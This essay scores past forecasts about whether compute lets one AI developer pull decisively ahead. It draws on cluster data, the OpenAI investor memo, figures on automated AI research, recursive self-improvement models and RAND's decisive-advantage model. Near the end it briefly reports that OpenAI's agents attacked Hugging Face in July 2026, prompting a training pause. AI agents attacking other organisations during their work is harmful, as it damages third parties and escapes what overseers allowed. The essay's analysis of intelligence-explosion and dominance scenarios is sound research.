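Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, is easier to score because it gives sizes and approximate dates.

| Approximate year | Largest training cluster, in H100-equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | 100 MW |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million | 10 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 GW |

The first two rows are accurate. Colossus 1 matched the first row in September 2024, and by the end of November 2026 two sites had passed a gigawatt, with 1.48 million and 0.82 million H100-equivalents. The 2028 row looks too high for a single site, because the largest one planned for that year is less than a quarter of that size. A developer might still reach ten gigawatts by training one model across several sites, a method Google already uses.

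Aschenbrenner expected better algorithms to matter about as much as bigger clusters in the race, and he feared that China would get these algorithms because of poor security. As laboratories stopped publishing, he thought their approaches would diverge, some would pull far ahead, and open-source developers would find it much harder to compete. Open-weight models have hardly fallen further behind since, so his forecast about chips has held up better than his forecast about algorithmic secrets.

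*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes a leading company called OpenBrain whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In 2027 OpenBrain has about 20% of the world's AI compute. In one of the two endings, the American government makes its rivals sell it most of their compute, which raises its share to half. Outspending everyone would not be enough to reach that share.

The 20% is plausible. OpenAI used roughly 10% to 15% of the AI compute running at the end of 2025. If its share grows by a third each year, as it did in 2025, it would reach about 18% to 27% at the end of 2027. The assumed lead fits the public rankings less well. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI was less than a month behind Anthropic, while Google, Meta and xAI were each about seven months behind. But the scenario follows models that companies use internally, which could be further apart than the released ones.

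### OpenAI's memo to investors

OpenAI made a newer forecast of this kind in spring 2026. Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?*, citing a Bloomberg report, describes a memo in which OpenAI told investors that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025 and estimated Anthropic's at 1.4. It expected to have a "low-double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027 and Anthropic to have seven to eight. It said its build-up was "materially ahead and widening" even if Anthropic reached the higher figure.

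The gap in gigawatts does widen, from 0.5 to at least two, but the lag between two developers depends on the ratio of their compute, which need not widen. In 2025 the ratio was 1.9 ÷ 1.4, or about 1.36. It would fall to 1.25 if OpenAI reached ten gigawatts and Anthropic eight, and rise to about 1.7 if OpenAI reached 12 and Anthropic seven. A ratio of 1.7 gives a lead of just over two months when effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so OpenAI's own numbers don't imply that Anthropic can't catch up.

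The memo was mostly about serving customers, and called compute "a product constraint". Anthropic had just announced its Mythos model but had given only selected partners access, because the model could attack software. The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic* reports that some observers doubted whether Anthropic had enough compute to offer the model widely. If a shortage of compute also limited the release, it didn't last long. At the end of May Anthropic said it expected to bring models of that class to all its customers within weeks, and in June its Claude Fable 5 took first place on Epoch AI's index.

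Anthropic also overtook OpenAI commercially. Tech Brew reported in May that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $47 billion, compared with an estimated $30 billion to $33 billion for OpenAI. Parekh (2026), an investor who writes a newsletter, compared the two again in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* on 26 November. He listed compute commitments of $895 billion for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI, and gave their best models the same score, 174. Commitments are promises to spend and don't show how many chips are running, but outside forecasts also put the two companies at about the same capacity, five to six gigawatts each, by the end of 2026.

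### The scores

The table scores each forecast on the evidence available in early December 2026. The Google memo took the opposite side on all three claims, so for the memo, "borne out" means that the memo was right.

| Forecast | Claim | What it predicted | Score | Evidence and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, July 2017 | Compute | Hardware spending must grow exponentially | Borne out | OpenAI's R&D compute cost about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025 |
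| Sutskever, July 2017 | Compute | Under $10 billion of hardware is enough for AGI | Not yet testable | No agreed AGI by December 2026 |
| Musk, January 2018 | Runaway | Without drastic action, only Google will matter | Failed | GPT-4 outscored Google's PaLM 2, May 2023 |
| Musk, December 2018 | Compute | OpenAI needs billions a year | Borne out, though not "immediately" | OpenAI's spending in 2024 |
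| Sutton, March 2019 | Compute | Methods that use more computation win | Borne out | The Transformer's advantage over older designs grew with compute, 2017 to 2023 |
| Branwen, May 2020 | Compute | Larger networks gain new abilities | Borne out | GPT-4, March 2023 |
| Anthropic, April 2023 | Compute | The next model needs about $1 billion | Borne out | Leading models cost several billion dollars, mid-2026 |
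| Anthropic, April 2023 | Narrowing | Nobody catches the makers of the best 2025/26 models | Not yet testable | Depends on models from 2027 onwards |
| Google memo, April 2023 | Compute | Large models have no long-run advantage | Failed | Leading models cost several billion dollars, mid-2026 |
| Google memo, April 2023 | Narrowing | Open models eclipse OpenAI's | Failed so far | Open models about four months behind, May 2026 |
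| Google memo, April 2023 | Runaway | Neither Google nor OpenAI wins | Borne out so far | 12 changes of leading laboratory by November 2026 |
| Altman, June 2023 | Runaway | Nobody can compete with OpenAI | Failed | Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, March 2024 |
| Altman, June 2023 | Narrowing | Small teams can't compete | Borne out so far | No small team had led by December 2026 |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Compute | A one-gigawatt cluster in about 2026 | Borne out | Two sites passed a gigawatt by November 2026 |
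| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Compute | A ten-gigawatt cluster in about 2028 | Not yet testable | Largest site planned for 2028 is 2.3 gigawatts |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Narrowing | Open developers find it much harder to compete | Failed so far | Lag of three months before October 2025, four in early 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Runaway | One company leads with a fifth of the world's compute in 2027 | Not yet testable | OpenAI had 10% to 15% at the end of 2025 |
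| OpenAI, spring 2026 | Runaway | Its compute lead over Anthropic widens | Not yet testable | Due at the end of 2027 |

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) illustrates why the compute claim did so much better than the runaway claim, since money was necessary to compete at the front but not enough to win. It says that only five companies have been able to spend the billions that a leading model now costs, and that three of them aren't succeeding. It attributes Meta's lack of success to disorder and frequent changes of leadership.

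The compute claim was also the easiest to get right. World AI computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since the start of 2022, according to Second Thoughts, so almost any forecast of large growth would have been correct. In 2017, Sutskever's request for $12 million was considered large.

### Why the wording matters

Several of these forecasts would be hard to prove wrong. Sernau wrote "eventually" and gave no date. Musk and Sernau both attached conditions, so either could explain an apparent failure by saying that someone had met them. Words such as "compete", "relevant" and "catch up" have no agreed threshold, and a small change in the threshold can change whether a forecast counts as correct.

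Each of the five leading American developers can be counted as keeping up if its best model scores within a certain number of points of the leader on Epoch AI's index.

| Distance from the leader | Developers keeping up, end of 2025 | Developers keeping up, end of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 7 points (about 6 months) | 3 | 2 |
| Within 9 points (about 8 months) | 4 | 5 |

On the same scores, the field narrowed over those seven months with a limit of seven points but widened with a limit of nine, because Google, Meta and xAI were all about eight points behind in July.

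The forecasters also had motives for their forecasts. Anthropic was asking investors for money that would help it become one of the companies nobody could catch. Altman was talking to people who might compete with him. Musk wanted control of OpenAI or a merger with Tesla, and Sernau wanted Google to work more openly. These motives don't make the forecasts wrong, but they probably led the forecasters to speak more strongly than they would have if they were betting their own money on a precise outcome.

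A forecast that could clearly fail would name the developers, the measure, the threshold and the date. For the three claims, it might say:

- **Compute:** No developer that spends less than $1 billion on research and development compute in 2027 will release a model within seven points of the top of Epoch AI's index in 2028.
- **Narrowing:** At the end of 2028, no more than three developers in the world will have a model within seven points of the top.
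- **Runaway:** The developer using the most H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 will lead the index on at least nine days in ten during 2028, with a larger lead at the end of the year than at the start.

The compute version depends on figures that few companies publish, so a forecaster would have to say in advance whose estimate counts.

Public estimates are enough to test the runaway version on past data. OpenAI had the most chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A forecast on that basis that OpenAI would lead on nine days in ten during 2026 would have failed by the end of the summer, because Anthropic had moved ahead in June. That one failure doesn't rule out a runaway lead later. A forecaster who still expects one could give it a probability, such as 20% by the end of 2028, and others could compare that with the results over several years.

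## Whether compute could give one project a decisive lead

Every runaway forecast whose deadline has passed has failed, but the main argument for a runaway lead depends on something that has only recently begun, which is AI systems doing AI research. If chips can run researchers, the project with the most chips has the most researchers. They find better methods, and better methods let the same chips run more or better researchers. The full argument has five premises:

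1. One project holds far more compute than any rival.
2. AI systems can do AI research, so compute buys researchers.
3. The returns to that research do not fade.
4. Rivals cannot buy, rent or copy their way back.
5. A lead in capability becomes lasting economic or strategic dominance.

The conclusion depends on all five being true. If each had an 80% chance and they were independent, the conclusion would have about a 33% chance. They aren't independent, because very fast progress would also make a leader harder to copy, so multiplying their probabilities probably gives too low a figure.

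### One project with far more compute

No project had a large lead in compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the most chips, but by Epoch AI's estimates it had only about 1.1 times as many as Google DeepMind and 1.5 times as many as Anthropic. Forecasters expected Anthropic to catch up by the end of 2026.

Compute could still give one project a decisive lead. Lenders could stop lending to all but the strongest borrowers, or a government could pool several companies' chips in one project, as happens in one ending of *AI 2027*. And if AI speeds up its own development strongly enough, a fairly small advantage in chips might suffice.

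### Whether compute buys researchers

Most of the evidence comes from the laboratories. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the best-known figure, which is 26% for August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic calculated the share by sorting its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighting each by the staff time it takes, and rating how far Claude had automated it. People still supervise the work that Claude "leads". Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

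OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports estimated success rates on research tasks for coding agents, AI systems that program on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

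OpenAI's researchers clearly value the agents. By October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. When researchers were asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers support the idea that compute can supply research labour, though they are opinions about a hypothetical trade. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that more research activity doesn't by itself establish faster scientific progress.

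METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to measure how fast its models were improving, and saw unreleased results and compute data. *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, a report in the Argentine newspaper Diario Popular that cites the Associated Press, states that the models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, and thought growth in compute did not explain it. Anthropic's own earlier measurements had found no sustained doubling of its pace.

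METR's study is the best evidence so far, but it isn't fully independent, because Anthropic could censor confidential material and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which might exaggerate the improvement. It added that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. METR found that Anthropic's researchers still use AI mostly as an assistant, though it saw signs that AI's autonomous contributions could soon matter more.

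### When progress sustains itself

A one-time doubling of pace would not create a runaway lead. For that, each improvement has to bring the next one sooner, even if the project adds no chips or staff. Tom Cunningham of METR and eight colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They find that it happens when

return to research × research gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better methods > 1

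Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. If the product of the factors is below 1, progress slows unless someone adds more inputs. If it is exactly 1, methods improve at a constant rate, and if it is above 1, they improve faster and faster.

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year. They measure capability on Epoch AI's index and put the last factor at about 6.5, so doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. The remaining factor therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

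Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has recently added about 9% to productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview. Over 16 points, a fourfold gain is ln(4) ÷ 16, or about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even that is very likely too high. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold over the same 16 points.

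By October, some Anthropic employees claimed in informal polls that Claude made them up to 12 times as fast. But Anthropic's best released model was probably close to 169 on the index by then, about 27 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so even a twelvefold gain comes to a speedup of only about 9% per point.

However, a two-year average can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight of the 16 points, the return over those eight would have been 17%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

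The main calculation also leaves out revenue. A better model earns more, and the developer can spend that income on chips, which creates a second feedback loop. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year while the best score has risen 14 points a year. If better models caused all of that growth, the loop through training compute alone would add ln(3) ÷ 14 × 6.5, or about 0.5, to the existing 0.6, and the total would pass 1. This estimate is generous because some of the growth comes from new products and customers, and investors pay for much of the spending. The loop also stops when the company can't get a larger share of the world's chips. Still, the estimate suggests that a leader's income could matter as much as its automated researchers.

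### Why returns might fade

AI may speed up only some parts of AI development. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI cuts the compute for one of them by a factor of 100. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so the developer almost doubles its efficiency, but further improvements to that process could save at most another half unit. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, such as making a model run more efficiently, and less with new model designs.

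Methods that work only at large scale set another limit. In the extreme version that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. A project with T = 10 reaches a capability of 30 when A is 3 and 100 when A is 10, but raising A further adds nothing. A rival with three times as much compute can reach 900 before better methods stop helping. If real methods worked like this, automated research would stall everywhere without more chips, but the project with the most compute would stall last and at the highest capability.

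Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, concentrates on the tasks that AI can't yet do. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, he treats AI research as a long list of tasks. Capability is the share of the list that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work a given amount of compute can do. Because the tasks depend on each other, the ones that still need people eventually hold up the rest. With unlimited compute,

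highest research output = output of the human researchers ÷ (share of tasks only people can do)^2.56

The exponent comes from the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. If AI can do half of the tasks, a project can raise its research output at most about sixfold, however many chips it buys. If AI can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370-fold. Putting Anthropic's 26% into the formula gives a limit of about 2.2-fold. This estimate is crude because Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, and people still supervise the tasks it does lead.

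Runaway progress therefore needs capability and efficiency to improve quickly at the same time. If only efficiency improves, the human tasks become a bottleneck. If only capability improves, the project spreads the same chips over more tasks without gaining any more automated researchers. Tadepalli expresses both requirements as returns that must exceed 1:

- **Efficiency returns** are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff, 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07.
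- **Capability returns** are 3.45. Tadepalli infers them from METR's time horizons. He estimates that each time the horizon doubles, AI can take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people.

Both are above 1, but efficiency is only slightly above it. When he drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible range of each input, both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns that the 49% figure isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose.

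The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty. Tadepalli combined four estimates of it, ranging from 0.09 to 1.17 a year in natural logarithms, or from about 9% to more than threefold. The lowest is based on work by Gundlach and colleagues and includes only gains that don't depend on scale. Using only that estimate, efficiency returns would be about 0.1 and progress would quickly slow. Researchers who doubt an explosion may therefore disagree with those who expect one mostly about how many of the past gains would have happened without bigger training runs.

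In Tadepalli's model, neither condition depends on the number of chips, so extra compute speeds up a project's research but doesn't determine whether progress runs away. If the conditions hold for the leader, they also hold for a rival with a tenth of its chips, though later. The model omits shortages of compute for experiments, which might hurt such a rival most.

### Forethought's estimates

Forethought had already estimated the returns to software research in two 2025 papers, Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and Davidson and Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* Both start from a point where AI has automated all AI research, and the researchers estimate how many times software efficiency doubles whenever total research input doubles. If the answer is 1.2, doubling research input makes the software about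 2.3 times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.3 times as many automated researchers. That is more than the next doubling of research input requires, so progress speeds up. Progress slows if the answer is 0.8, because efficiency then rises only 1.7-fold.

Tadepalli reports that Eth and Davidson put the figure between 1 and 4. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate, from computer vision data, is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. These ranges agree fairly well with Tadepalli's own, 0.45 to 2.52. However, Forethought's figures apply to a situation that no laboratory has reached, and the computer vision range is consistent with either slowing or accelerating progress.

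### Two projects with a threefold gap

A laboratory that has fallen behind can usually build a large site within two years, rent chips (even from a rival) or copy the leader's methods. How well these options work depends on how strongly research feeds on itself. Suppose project A has three times as many chips as project B, both start with equally good methods, and neither adds chips or staff. As a simplification of Cunningham and colleagues' model, let methods improve at a speed of

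(efficiency of methods × chips)^m

The exponent m is the product from their condition. Their estimate of 9% a point gives m ≈ 0.6, which is weak feedback, while a return of 20% a point would give m = 1.3, which is strong. B has one unit of chips, A and B both start with an efficiency of 1, and B's methods at first improve at 100% a year. The table shows A's lead in effective compute. In the columns with copying, B uses the better of its own methods and those A had four months earlier.

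| Time | Weak feedback | Weak, with copying | Strong feedback | Strong, with copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3× | 3× | 3× | 3× |
| 6 months | 4.3× | 4.3× | 46× | 36× |
| 9 months | 4.9× | 4.7× | 14,000× | 2,800× |
| 3 years | 8.4× | 3.7× | No meaningful value | No meaningful value |
| 10 years | 12× | 3.2× | No meaningful value | No meaningful value |

Under weak feedback, A's lead grows for years if B copies nothing, but it never exceeds about 16-fold. If B does copy, the gap gradually shrinks back towards the original difference in chips. As progress slows, A gains less in any four months, so a modest leak is enough to stop A from pulling far ahead.

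Under strong feedback, copying barely helps B, because a four-month lag is long when methods improve a hundredfold in a few weeks. On paper, A's efficiency becomes infinite after less than ten months. Without copying, B reaches the same point after 40 months, so B is far behind for about 30 months. No real project could reach infinite efficiency, because experiments, data or physical chips would run short well before then, though nobody knows how long before.

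Smaller differences in chips would give shorter head starts. OpenAI's 1.5-fold advantage over Anthropic at the end of 2025 would give it a head start of about 16 months, and its 1.1-fold advantage over Google would give it less than five months.

A leader might also stop releasing its best models, which would prevent rivals from distilling them. The example would then make copying unrealistically easy for B, though it also doesn't let B buy chips. A sudden jump in A's abilities would probably attract a lot of money to its competitors, but in the strong case A would have pulled away before they could build anything with it.

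### From a lead to dominance

A project that pulled far ahead in AI research might not dominate other fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as writing faster training code, from the broad ones that produce economic output. Faster AI progress could be confined mostly to coding, mathematics and other work that is easy to verify, at least for a while.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes a temporary lead from one that reinforces itself. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that widens by itself until nothing the follower can feasibly do would restore the balance in time. Such an advantage doesn't require the leader to coerce anyone. Under this definition, the size of the lead matters less than whether it is growing.

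His model follows two blocs of countries and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in their hardware. These numbers determine whether the gaps grow:

- λx, λz and λh are the rates at which the gaps in quality, use and hardware grow by themselves. A negative rate means the gap closes. At −0.14, it halves in about five years.
- β is how much wider use improves the AI, and ρ is how much better AI widens its use.
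- μ is how much higher income speeds up investment in hardware.

A lead can reinforce itself in three ways. The last column shows how many of Sytsma's 4,000 simulations produced a hundredfold income gap within 20 years through each.

| Route | The gap widens if | Hundredfold gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion: better AI speeds up AI research | λx > 0 | 1,942 |
| Hardware moat: income buys chips, whose use improves the AI | βμ > λx(λh + μ) | 80 |
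| Deployment flywheel: wide use improves the AI, which widens its use | βρ > λxλz | 2 |

If a follower closes the gaps in quality and use at a rate of 0.2 a year each, then λx × λz = 0.04. When β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is below 0.04, so the lead fades. When both are 0.9, their product is 0.81 and the lead widens, even though the follower is learning quickly. The hardware moat matters most for this topic because it could make a lead in chips permanent without any automated research. The leader would only have to turn its higher income into chips faster than the follower could.

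About half of the simulations reached a hundredfold gap, but that share reflects the chosen parameter ranges more than real-world odds. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so roughly 62% of the draws assumed an intelligence explosion. By my arithmetic, about 78% of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether AI research accelerates itself.

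The upper limit of 0.50 comes from Forethought's estimate that automating AI research would speed up software progress by a factor of three to six. Sytsma took a factor of four, then assumed, as simplifications, that half of software progress matters for overall quality and that the leader keeps a quarter of the gain. He drew values from 0 to 1 for β and ρ because, as he says, there is no precedent to measure them by.

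The model is also about blocs rather than companies, which have no armies and must obey the governments where their data centres are. It assumes that AI can replace human labour completely. A shorter essay about the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, notes that the model tracks income rather than military power and leaves out allies and other countries. A decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense would need much more than a gap in income.

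Sytsma recommends watching how fast AI use is growing, how much of its income the leader invests in hardware, and how much its models learn from use. A single developer would pass a similar test if its lead over the next-best developer, measured on tasks without a maximum score, grew for several releases in a row while rivals knew its methods. No developer has clearly done so. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that the lead changed again in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index.

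### What could interrupt a runaway lead

Several near-equal leaders could reach strong feedback at about the same time. They would all speed up, and their order might change, but none would have years to act alone. This is currently the most likely obstacle to a decisive lead, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have similar amounts of compute and at least two of them report that AI is doing a growing share of their research. A head start of a few months could still matter if progress were fast enough.

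The companies that sell and rent chips could also stop one project from getting too many. Broadcom guaranteed loans for Anthropic's chips because it wanted a large customer, and SpaceX rents chips to a direct competitor. A supplier with only one buyer would be in a weak position, so suppliers will probably keep serving several. But Google both supplies Anthropic with chips and competes with it, and it might keep more of them for itself if it thought a decisive lead was close.

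Governments could intervene, but in Sytsma's simulations they usually acted too late to stop an intelligence explosion. The policy he tested denied the leader chips, supplies and new sites once its income reached five times the follower's. At full strength, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion but only 12% of those with one. A weak policy applied at the start was often more effective than a strong one applied later.

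Tadepalli suggests targeting efficiency returns instead. In his model, lowering them by about 6% would prevent an explosion, however fast capability improved. He does not explain how a government would enforce that, and it would be difficult because a more efficient method is an idea that a laboratory can use without telling anyone. Data centres are much easier to stop. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

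Fear of a decisive lead can make governments more reckless. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that an all-out race poses serious risks to American security, and that countries race because they expect the first to build artificial general intelligence to keep an overwhelming advantage. They propose making the United States more resilient, drawing on the ideas that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. A country that could withstand a rival's temporary lead would have less reason to panic about it.

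A leading project might also choose to pause its own work. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI also reports that its work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, and picked up after its response to the attack, partly because existing researchers moved to that work.

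At the field's usual pace, a project that stops completely for two weeks loses about 11% of its effective compute relative to rivals that carry on. Under strong feedback it would lose far more. If project A in the example were two weeks behind in its ninth month, its methods would be about a seventh as efficient as they would have been on schedule. The laboratory that would gain most from a runaway lead would then also have the strongest reason not to pause.
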